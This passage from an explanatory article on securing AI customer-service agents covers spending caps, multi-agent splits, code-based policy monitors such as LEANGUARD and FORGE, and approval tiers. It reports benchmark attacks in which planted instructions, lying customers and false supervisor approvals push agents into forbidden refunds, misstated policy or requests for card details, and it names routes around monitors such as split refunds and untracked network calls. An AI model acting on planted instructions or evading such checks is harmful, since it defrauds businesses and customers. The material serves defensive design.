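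Spending caps limit the loss when other safeguards fail. The refund tool has to enforce them using a running total stored outside the conversation, because a model can miscount and a customer can open a new conversation. A cap per customer also makes it less effective to repeat a request until an agent agrees. With a cap of $1,000 a day across the whole desk, a fault that takes six weeks to notice, about as long as Meta took, costs at most $42,000. Spending caps don't cover email address changes, so the number of those changes needs its own limit.

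### Splitting the work among agents

Security advice often recommends dividing a desk's duties among several agents to limit what an attacker gains by manipulating one of them. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to Model Context Protocol systems, such an attacker gains the combined powers of all the agent's tools. If one agent reads complaints and another issues refunds, an instruction planted in a complaint reaches an agent that can't move money.

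Splitting work between agents helps only if each agent also has narrower credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a sub-agent with too much authority as a separate threat, because it can do damage beyond its task. The two agents in the ServiceNow demonstration had separate jobs, but the second still ran with the administrator's full rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from adding permissions when it passes them on. Messages between agents matter too, because if the complaint reader can send free text to the refund agent, it can pass along the planted instruction.

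Splitting a case among several agents also has a drawback that security advice rarely mentions. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested whether agents still follow policy when they share a case. The agents checked customers' identities and looked for signs of money laundering at a simulated bank. Some cases required them to freeze an account or refer it to a person, and others required them not to.

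Li and Wang generated 100 cases from five scenarios and ran them on two models with three arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, three agents handled intake, research and the decision in turn. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to helpers with limited tools. In the second and third arrangements, each agent saw only the written handoffs from the other agents, not their conversations or tool results. These runs made up 596 of the study's 626 episodes. The other 30 tested whether having to search for the policy text affected the results, and it had no systematic effect.

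The main measure was how often a fact that mattered to the policy, once an agent had discovered it, disappeared before reaching the agent that needed it. For facts that had to cross two handoffs, the losses were:

| Model | Single agent | Three in sequence | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

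Lost facts caused both missed risks and false alarms. In one scenario, the missing fact was a hidden owner of the customer's company, so nobody screened that person. In another, the customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public role calls for extra checks. The date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people, but the handoff left these details out and the system escalated an innocent customer. With Qwen2.5-32B, the coordinator arrangement discovered important facts 27 times in 100 episodes, compared with 16 for the single agent, but then lost 22 of the 27.

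The study supports a narrower claim than the one in its subtitle, which is that decomposition degrades policy compliance. The single agent's score of zero is guaranteed because it has no handoff in which to lose anything. Only 8 of the 596 episodes (1.3%) ended with the task done, no critical violation and the right decision about escalation, which is too few to show that single agents comply better overall. For gpt-4.1-mini, each percentage in the table comes from one lost fact. Li and Wang also acknowledge that they tested no frontier models and only one kind of work, and that better handoff instructions might reduce the losses.

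Still, the mechanism is plausible for a service desk. A customer might mention in passing that she never placed the order, and an agent that summarises her message as "wants a refund for a kettle" would leave out a sign that her account may have been hijacked. Li and Wang suggest fixed handoff formats that specify what a summary must include. A form with an order number, a request type and a box for disputed purchases would preserve that warning and leave little room for a planted instruction to be passed on.

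For ordinary refunds, the narrow tool probably protects the kettle shop more than a second agent would, because a hijacked agent with that tool can do little more than refund orders to the people who paid for them. Splitting the work between two agents helps more on an internal help desk, where a single agent would read tickets from outsiders and also have the tools to reset passwords and assign administrator roles.

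## Checking each action against the policy in code

A narrow refund tool stops the kettle shop's money from going to a stranger's card, but it will still refund a kettle delivered 45 days ago unless code checks the delivery date. The standard design for such code is a reference monitor, which intercepts every attempt to use a protected resource and decides whether to allow it. The idea is much older than language models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1972 study for the US Air Force.

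On a service desk, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. When the model outputs a tool call, the monitor holds it, collects the facts that the policy depends on, and either releases the call or sends the model a refusal. If those facts come from records that an attacker can't alter, the decision doesn't depend on whether the model understood the policy or believed the attacker's lies.

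The monitor doesn't accept a customer's claim in the chat as fact. If she writes that the kettle arrived last week, the monitor reads the delivery date from the order record instead. It also ignores a ticket message claiming that a supervisor approved the refund. But customers are the best source on some questions, such as whether they want a refund or a replacement. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sensibly requires a tool result to confirm facts and eligibility, but relies on the customer's own messages for her choices and consent.

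### LEANGUARD's rule on day 45

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, a paper from November, describe a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its policies contain permits, requirements and forbids. A permit places an action in a class that the desk may carry out at all, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks the action outright. The monitor combines them as follows:

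allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and", so a single failure on the right-hand side is enough to stop the call. For the kettle shop, the rule might work out like this:

| Check | Delivered 12 days ago | Delivered 45 days ago | No delivery date on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit: verified customers may get refunds on their own orders | Holds | Holds | Holds |
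| Requirement: at most 30 days since delivery | Holds | Fails | Error |
| Forbid: the payment is under investigation for fraud | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

A permit that lets supervisors refund any order would not allow the day-45 refund, because a permit can't override an unmet requirement. To let supervisors make exceptions, a shop has to write the exception into the 30-day requirement itself.

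The condition about errors prevents a common failure. Suppose the shop had written its deadline as a forbid rule, "block the refund if more than 30 days have passed", and the delivery date were missing. Careless code couldn't establish that more than 30 days had passed, so it would skip the rule and release the money. LEANGUARD distinguishes missing evidence from a false statement and refuses the call.

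Rules can also depend on what happened earlier in the case. A policy can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or allow an operation only once. LEANGUARD records each call before running it. If the payment processor times out and the agent tries the same refund again, a once-only rule blocks the second attempt, even though nobody yet knows whether the first one worked.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean, for every possible history. This rules out a large class of bugs in the monitor, but not mistakes in the rules themselves, such as typing 60 days instead of 30.

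### What enforcement cost five small models

To measure the downsides of these checks, Sankar and colleagues wrote policies for the retail, airline and telecoms desks in τ²-bench, a service benchmark with simulated customers. An AI tool drafted the policies' 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, and people corrected them. The agents were five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each attempted 278 tasks.

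Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The count is a minimum because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented to each action. With the monitor, the agents executed no forbidden calls, which follows from the design because the same rules decided both what could run and what counted as forbidden.

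The more informative result is how many tasks the agents still completed:

| Desk | No monitor | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecoms | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback means the refusal names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With feedback, the overall loss was 1.8 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). When refusals gave no reason, the loss was 3.8 points, which is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.007).

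Retail lost about eight points, which the overall figure does not show. Part of the reason may be a rule that let an agent modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls. A real shop with a slightly too strict rule would have the same problem, and its log would show only that the monitor had enforced the policy correctly.

Even with feedback, agents later met the missing requirement and completed only 9.1% of the actions that the monitor had denied, compared with 5.5% without feedback. A low figure isn't necessarily bad, because many of the other denied actions should never have gone through.

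Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for small corrections to denied calls. Of 252 calls with a wrong detail, it found a permitted version of 88, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the conversations had ended, so it didn't help the agents. A refund tool with no field for the destination would have prevented those 64 mistakes.

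### An attack test that allowed no writes

LEANGUARD's results under attack look much better in some ways and much worse in others. Sankar and colleagues ran it on seven of the 14 domains in DTap, a platform for testing agents against hostile users (direct attacks) and planted instructions (indirect attacks). In this deployment, LEANGUARD required an explicit grant for each effect of a call, and the researchers issued grants for reading but none for writing.

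| Outcome, all five models | No monitor | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

An agent that can't write can't issue a forged refund, and it can't issue a genuine one either. These numbers therefore say little about how well a monitor distinguishes good writes from bad ones, which is what a service desk needs to know. In the customer-service domain, direct attacks fell from 72.4% to 7.2%, while completed tasks fell from 71.1% to 29.0%. (DTap failed to score several hundred customer-service conversations, more of them with the monitor than without, so those percentages are rough.)

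In telecoms, the permissions fit the work because legitimate tasks rarely needed writes. Agents completed 75.3% of those tasks with the monitor and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. By contrast, the monitor blocked patient registration in the medical domain, which accounts for about half of the legitimate tasks lost overall. Granting the writes that each task needed would surely have raised the completion rate, but it would probably also have let some attacks succeed again.

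In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the monitor, it allowed no tool call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls at all. The harm came from the agent's replies, which, for example, misstated company policy or made up a reason to ask for card details. As in the Air Canada case, checking tool calls can't prevent such replies.

### Tracing an action back to its sources

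A refund can satisfy every rule about dates and amounts even if a stranger's instruction caused it. This can happen when a supervisor asks the agent to deal with the open complaints and one of them contains a planted instruction. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, addresses this problem by recording which messages may have influenced each action.

FORGE builds a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first may have affected the second. A model reads its whole context before it produces anything, so FORGE assumes that each output depends on everything in that context. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find the texts and records that may have led to it. It then evaluates the policy's rules, which are in Datalog, a database language made of if-then statements. One of the examples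 in the paper covers a missing approval:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The part before `:-` is true if everything after it is true. The rule denies action *a* if *a* is a protected call and has no approval. The kettle shop could classify every refund above $200 as protected. Other rules define what counts as an approval, and these rules use the graph.

Palumbo and colleagues tested such a rule on a group of agents that look up drug safety information. An approval counted only if a particular tool had returned it and it appeared in the history of the agent making the request. An approval for an earlier session didn't count. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and after each refusal they obtained approval and carried on. All 15 runs reached the right answer either way, but they averaged 67 seconds with FORGE and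 59 without it.

The same graph supports rules about where data came from. FORGE can deny any action that sends information outside the organisation if untrusted text influenced the action and the information may include sensitive data. This rule would have stopped the copying between tickets in AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration if someone had configured the system to treat tickets visible to outsiders as outside the organisation.

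Almost everything a service desk does starts with text from a stranger, so a policy that blocks actions whenever the context contains untrusted text would stop the desk from working. Palumbo and colleagues measured this problem on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, using GPT-4o as the agent. Every configuration below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

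| Extra defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed (no attack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the allowed tools from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Actions and destinations must trace to the user or a trusted record | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The last row is FORGE's own policy, which lets an agent act after reading untrusted text if, for example, the account receiving a payment appeared in the user's request. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the stricter rule in the row above, with about the same security. Their completion rate was still 21 points lower than with no extra defence, and 11 points lower than with the tool list, which is much simpler. Whether the further drop in attacks from 3.1% to 0.9% justifies losing those 11 points depends on how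 much a successful attack would cost, and it may not for a kettle shop with capped refunds.

### FORGE on customer-service tasks

Enforcement improved most agents' performance on ordinary service tasks. An early test of FORGE drew attention because the success rate rose from 58% to 98%, but it covered only six selected tasks, as Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS*. Palumbo and colleagues have since run all of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each, with much stronger models than those in the LEANGUARD study. They left out the telecom tasks because the best agents already solve nearly all of them.

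| Agent | Airline, no monitor | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no monitor | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

GPT-5.2 improved the most, while Gemini did slightly worse. Agents also became more consistent. The share of airline tasks they solved in all four runs rose from 58.0% to 67.3%, and the share of retail tasks rose from 71.9% to 74.6%.

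FORGE denied 246 calls in 199 of the 1,968 conversations, and 160 of those 199 still succeeded. The denied calls were mundane and included 42 denied under the rules for cancelling a flight, 24 that would have sent a refund to the wrong place, and 22 that would have added bags the customer hadn't asked for.

The gains came from the tasks where FORGE intervened. On airline tasks where it denied at least one call, single-run success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other airline tasks, the success rate was 84.8% with or without the monitor, so luck is an unlikely explanation. When FORGE denies a cancellation and gives the reason, the agent can tell the traveller that the ticket doesn't qualify. Without the monitor, the agent cancels the flight and fails the task.

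FORGE also added little delay or expense. The median decision took less than a millisecond, conversations took at most a few percent longer, and the cost of running the models rose by less than 4%.

High task success doesn't prove compliance, however, because the benchmark mostly compares the final database with the correct one. Palumbo and colleagues reviewed the unmonitored retail conversations and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer. The benchmark gave 13 of them full marks. It also gave full marks to two conversations in which the agent changed an address without asking the customer to confirm.

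The monitor also can't catch violations of a policy rule that nobody added to its own rules. Both benchmark policies limit agents to one tool call at a time. FORGE's rules omitted this limit, and agents broke it in about 34% of the airline turns where they used tools, with or without FORGE.

### Generated code, a second model or a guide

Someone has to turn the company's policy into rules, and large companies have long policies. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM Research that automates most of this work. A language model reads the policy document and assigns each passage to the tools it affects. It then writes a Python check for each tool and revises the code until it passes tests that the model derived from the policy. These steps happen before the service desk goes live,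 and ToolGuard runs only the finished Python during conversations. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component for Langflow's agent-building software, so the method has started to reach ordinary developers.

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues built as an alternative, uses a second language model to check each write before it runs. This model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet answered the question about insurance.

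PolicyGuide, a later system from the same researchers, intervenes earlier, before the agent chooses an action. It converts the policy into a map of the steps a compliant conversation would follow. Each time the customer writes, a second model identifies which step the case has reached and gives the agent its next instruction.

Kang and colleagues compared the three on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Each figure is the share of tasks that an agent solved in all four runs. The second model was always the same model that the agent used.

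| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 68% |

ToolGuard helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models. It was good at stopping forbidden changes but also stopped many legitimate ones, blocking 71% to 79% of all attempted writes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably made a change the customer was entitled to in 13 of 26 tasks without ToolGuard, but in only five with it.

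The version of ToolGuard in this test couldn't see the conversation, and Kang and colleagues show why that limits any check. Let *p* be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given everything that happened beforehand. A check that sees only the call, *A*, has an unavoidable extra error of

E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

which is the average variance of *p* among conversations that end in the same call. Suppose that half of a set of identical bookings follow a clear "yes" from the customer and the other half don't. Then *p* is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The best available guess is ½, and the extra error, measured as a squared difference, is ¼. The check might as well toss a coin. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

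The desk can also get that information without a second model, by showing the customer a confirmation button and storing the click as a record that ordinary code can read. LEANGUARD assumes such a confirmation screen. In its τ²-bench test, however, another model replaced the screen by reading the dialogue, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The results for LEANGUARD, the strictest of these systems, therefore depended partly on a model's reading of the conversation.

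The researchers who ran the comparison also built two of the three guards, and some of the comparison favours them. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so several of the differences for individual models could be chance. The clearest result is in telecoms, where fixing a phone means following diagnostic steps in order. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, reliable success was 19% without a guard, 20% with PolicyGuard and 61% with PolicyGuide. In retail, all three figures were around 60%. Guidance seems to help when the policy is a procedure and to add little when it is a list of conditions.

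The second model reduces successful attacks but doesn't stop them all. When Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 against CRAFT, the simulated lying customer from the IBM study, attacks succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard reliably handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal, but only 21 when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval. At Amazon Web Services, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model specially for this work in *AgentPolicyForge*. It cut the attack success rate by 40–44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, so more than half of the successful attacks remained.

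The PolicyGuide paper acknowledges another weakness. The system intercepts the first unauthorised write after each customer message, then does not intervene again until the customer sends another message. An agent that ignores the warning and immediately repeats the call gets through, so PolicyGuide works more as advice than as enforcement.

Both systems also have more overhead than code. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 per conversation, which is small compared with the price of a human agent. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard for comparison, it made simulated conversations 74% longer. A Datalog query, by contrast, takes less than a millisecond.

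The kettle shop should probably use both the second model and the code check, with the code last. The second model can detect that the customer never agreed to a replacement, and the date check then determines whether the deadline has passed, regardless of either model's output.

### When the rule isn't the policy

A monitor can only enforce the rules it has, and the guarantees of LEANGUARD and FORGE don't cover translating written policy into those rules. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners studied the mistakes a language model makes in this translation. Their system, NOMOS, has a model propose rules and checks them mechanically before any of them goes live.

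Of the proposed rules, 37% had a structural defect in the airline policy and 13% in the retail policy. One rule was meant to make agents authenticate the customer before doing anything else. It blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two that perform the login, so no conversation could have started. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Other rules depended on inputs that the relevant tool doesn't accept. A much larger model also proposed defective rules, though at a lower rate.

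A program can easily find these defects. A rule can also be well formed but wrong, so Yu and colleagues replay old conversations to see what the new rules would have blocked. One rule would have refused 96% of the calls in conversations that had gone well. Any service desk with a few months of tickets could run the same test before switching on a monitor, though old tickets are better for finding rules that are too strict than ones that are too loose.

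With the repaired rules, the share of writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The starting figures are far higher than LEANGUARD's 28 conversations in 1,390, probably mostly because the two studies counted different things. The NOMOS figures include writes without proper confirmation, which LEANGUARD left out. A more lenient reading of the confirmation rule lowers the airline starting figure to 36.8%. Two careful teams can therefore report very different violation rates for the same policy because they translated it differently.

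Omitted rules are harder to catch than defects in the code because a missing rule produces no error message. The desk finds out only when something goes wrong, such as someone getting a refund they shouldn't have. In a study by Zwerdling and colleagues, the best model found 77% of the policy passages that applied to each tool. It did worse when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document, which real company documents tend to contain. The best guards, built on a human-written mapping, passed an average of 82% of the tests for each tool. Newer models would presumably do better.

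Some translations are loose by choice. FORGE's airline rules accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, without tying it to a particular booking. A traveller who agreed to change one flight has, as far as the rule can tell, also agreed to change the next. (Binding an approval to one exact action solves this.)

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) also describes workflows that break the policy even though every step passes its own check. For example, if the shop requires a review for refunds above $200, three refunds of $100 on the same order will avoid it. Both LEANGUARD and FORGE can add up earlier actions, so they can catch this, but only if whoever writes the policy includes a rule for the total.

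### Wrong facts, side doors and hard cases

The guarantees also hold only if the monitor's facts are true. If a courier's system records the wrong delivery date, the 30-day check will use that date. A more serious problem is a record that the agent can change, such as a ticket note that the customer passed an identity check. The monitor should therefore read identity from the login system and delivery dates from the courier, never from fields that the agent can fill in.

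Some conditions have no independent record to check against. FORGE's airline policy lets an insured traveller cancel for health or weather reasons. The code can confirm the insurance but relies on the traveller for the reason, so an insured traveller who lies can still cancel unless the airline asks for a doctor's note.

Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's guarantee holds only if the facts are accurate and the monitor intercepts every relevant action. Their software covers the usual ways agents call tools and send web requests, but code that opens a network connection another way would bypass it. Tools that can do almost anything are a problem even when the monitor intercepts their calls. LEANGUARD couldn't determine what a general shell command would do, so it blocked all 2,728 that the agents tried in DTap. This was the right choice, and it also suggests that a service desk shouldn't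 have a general shell tool like the one Cline's issue-reading agent had.

Like the identity check on address changes, the date check is most reliable inside the operation itself, in this case the shop's refund service. A separate monitor is still useful for rules about the conversation, which the refund service has no information about.

The last kind of rule requires judgement. Suppose a customer writes on day 45 that she was in hospital when the deadline passed, and the policy allows exceptions for hardship. No field in the order record shows whether this qualifies. Sankar and colleagues avoided the problem by formalising only the parts of each policy that a check on tools can enforce. FORGE allows a rule to call a language model, and Palumbo and colleagues used this in a test where one agent had to avoid revealing private details to another. They describe such checks as inherently probabilistic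 and their error rate under attack as an open question. Using one for hardship claims would also bring back the weakness that the monitor was meant to remove, since a moving story that gets the agent to grant an exception may well get the checking model to allow it.

Code can still limit the damage in these cases. The shop can require that any refund after day 30 have a recorded decision by an employee and not exceed the price of the order. The monitor then only has to check that the decision exists and covers this refund, while the employee decides whether to believe the customer.

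## Deciding which actions need no approval

An employee can judge hardship claims because few customers make them. If the kettle shop sent her every refund, it would gain little from using an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. The shop therefore has to decide which write actions, such as refunds, the agent may take with only code checking them.

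### Five criteria

An action is safer if someone can undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the company. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a sale. Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. An employee can reopen a ticket that the agent wrongly closed, but if the ticket reported fraud, the money may already be gone.

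Whether an action needs approval also depends on the size of the possible loss and how many times the agent can repeat the action. A single $20 credit is a small loss, but if a thousand strangers can each get one, the loss could reach $20,000.

Actions that affect identity or access, such as changing an account's email address, need stricter treatment than other actions that cost nothing.

Another criterion is whether an action can expose other people's data. It applies even to read-only tools, because no one can take back a disclosure.

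The last criterion is whether code can verify the conditions for the action. An action that depends on the user's explanation, such as a claim of hardship, needs a person's approval even when the sum is fairly small.

It is better to let a serious problem on any one of the five criteria move an action into a stricter tier than to add up its scores on all five. Adding them up would let a good score on money cancel out a bad one on access, so a change of email address would look safe.

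### One company's tiers

Dayos, an AI automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own ServiceNow system with an agent that handles every internal IT ticket. In a case study published by IMDA, the company scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
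|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act without an engineer |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The lower two rows are sensible, but the first is questionable. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, which is true if the right employee asked for it. If a stranger asked, a second reset would lock the stranger out but would not recover any email they had already read.

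The safeguards for this tier don't address that problem. The agent proposes an action and the user confirms it, but an impostor would confirm it too. A reviewer also audits a sample of the actions biweekly, which is soon enough to correct a wrong ticket category but probably too late to stop an intruder. The case study mentions no identity check, though employees may well have logged in before filing a ticket. Resets could reasonably stay in the top tier if there is a sound check, but otherwise they would belong in a lower tier under the company's own criteria.

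"Access requests" in the first tier and "permission changes" in the third may also overlap, since giving someone access to a shared folder is arguably both. A desk should assign tiers to operations in its software, not to ticket categories, because the agent often chooses the category after reading text that the requester wrote.

### Sorting the refund desk's tools

Most of the kettle shop's five tools belong in more than one tier, depending on how the agent uses them:

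| Tier | Actions | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run alone | Look up an order; add an internal note; close an ordinary ticket | The order belongs to the verified customer, and an employee can reopen the ticket |
| Run within a cap | Refund an order within 30 days; reply by email; change an email address | Refunds go to the original payment method and replies to the address on file; the address change needs a code from a factor already registered |
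| Ask a person | Refund above the cap or after day 30; pay a customer whose card has closed; change the address of someone who has lost every registered factor | Code can't verify the story, or the loss is too large |
| Never | Rewrite ticket history; record an identity check as passed; switch off a second factor; raise its own caps | The agent could defeat a safeguard that other decisions rely on |

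"Never" means the agent has no tool for the action. An employee may still take some of these actions through another system, where no customer message can trigger them.

Email replies are in the second tier because no one can recall a sent message. But a shop that had a person approve every reply would be running an ordinary help desk with an AI drafting assistant. A cap on the number of messages limits how far a false statement can spread, though it doesn't make any one reply accurate. For promises about money, the shop can insert approved wording from a template.

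Address changes are the hardest actions to classify. Even after checking a code from a registered factor, the shop should notify the old address and limit the number of changes, in case the check itself is faulty, as it was at Meta.

### When a review pays for itself

The cap on refunds can come from a simple calculation. The figures here are an illustration and don't describe any real desk. Suppose 1% of refund requests are hostile and the agent grants 20% of those. A reviewer stops 80% of the bad refunds that reach her, and each review costs $3 of her time. Reviewing a request then pays if the refund is larger than

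L = c / (h × s × d)

where c is the cost of a review, h is the hostile share of requests, s is the share of hostile requests that the agent grants, and d is the share of bad refunds that the reviewer stops. Here h × s × d is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0016. Each review prevents a loss of 0.16 cents for every dollar at stake, so it pays above $3 / 0.0016, or $1,875. The kettle shop probably sells nothing that expensive, and on these figures it would review no refunds at all.

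If a trick spreads online and 20% of requests become hostile, the threshold falls to about $94. The threshold is also sensitive to the agent:

| Hostile share of requests | Hostile requests the agent grants | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | $6,250 |
| 1% | 20% | $1,875 |
| 20% | 20% | $94 |
| 20% | 70% | $27 |

The 6% is about how often Claude Opus 4.8 made forbidden calls in the simulated shop with hostile customers, and the 70% is how often planned deception worked on GPT-4o in the airline tests. Neither rate will transfer exactly to a real desk. Tricks usually spread because they work, so the hostile share and the success rate are likely to rise together. The last row is therefore closer to a bad week than the third row is.

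The formula leaves out ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent also wrongly refunds 1% of honest requests, and the reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes as well. With 1% of requests hostile, the threshold then falls from $1,875 to about $315. For a desk that attackers seldom target, ordinary mistakes may be the main reason for review.

It also assumes that the shop loses exactly the amount of the refund. If the customer sends back a working kettle, the shop loses less. If the action is changing an email address, the loss depends on what a stranger can do with the account, and may be far more than the value of any single order. The 80% may also be optimistic for a reviewer who sees hundreds of good refunds for each bad one.

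### Why a fixed cap isn't enough

Suppose the shop lets the agent refund up to $200 without review. While 1% of requests are hostile, that cap is stricter than the calculation requires. After the trick spreads, a person should review refunds between $94 and $200, but the unchanged cap still lets the agent issue them alone. Attackers who learn the cap will also ask for slightly less than $200, so the average bad refund will be near the maximum.

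The shop may not notice the change in its traffic. Say it normally gets 1,000 refund requests a week, of which ten are hostile and two succeed. If hostile requests grow to 20% of the total while honest requests stay the same, the shop will get about 248 hostile requests a week. Total traffic will rise by only 24%, which the shop might mistake for the effect of a sale, but bad refunds will rise from two a week to about 50, costing up to $10,000.

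The shop therefore needs rate limits as well as a cap on each refund. A limit set at twice the usual number of requests would never trigger in this example, so the limits have to apply to specific kinds of refund. The shop could count refunds just under the cap, refunds where the customer keeps the goods, or refunds to accounts whose address changed that week. A sudden jump in any of these is easier to see than a 24% rise in all requests.

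A ceiling on the total also limits the loss when no one recognises the pattern. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, uses one for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the maximum bank transfer at total base salary plus a margin, and hardware outside the agent blocks anything above it. This works well for payroll because the total barely changes each month. A shop's refunds jump every January, so its ceiling has to allow for that increase and will catch less.

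When a limit trips, the refund tool should stop issuing refunds without approval and send further requests to an employee. If no employee is available, the refunds should wait. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails or a supervisor is unreachable. An attacker could trip the limit deliberately to delay honest customers, so the stop should cover only the affected kind of refund where possible. A person should have to lift the stop, because an attacker can wait for one that resets automatically at midnight.

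The limits also have to apply to the combined total of split requests, so that three $100 refunds trigger a review set at $200. The shop should add up refunds, store credit and gift cards for each order and each customer, over weeks as well as within one conversation. Someone with many accounts can still get around a limit for each customer, so the shop also needs limits for each payment card and for the whole desk. Shared cards and addresses will sometimes link honest members of a household, so the shop should send linked requests to a person rather than refuse them outright.

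### Where current guidance draws the line

IMDA's framework is the most specific of the current documents. Version 1.5, from May 2026, suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, so read literally, it would have a person approve every refund and every reply.

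The rest of the document supports a looser reading. IMDA describes one arrangement that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The kettle shop's cap works this way. IMDA also prefers fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and recommends closer monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance for organisations, so a company can ignore it without breaking a law.

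OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its list for agentic applications in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because an agent might need the refund tool without needing to decide by itself when to use it.

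*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a summary of OWASP's list by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends validating and authorising every high-impact tool action to counter tool misuse. Code can do the authorising, so the recommendation doesn't require human approval. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) also warns that polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. The list is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

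The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a request for information on how companies should supervise agents, escalate cases, control access and keep actions traceable, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Comments closed on 9 March 2026. The request is not binding and does not define which actions agents may take without approval.

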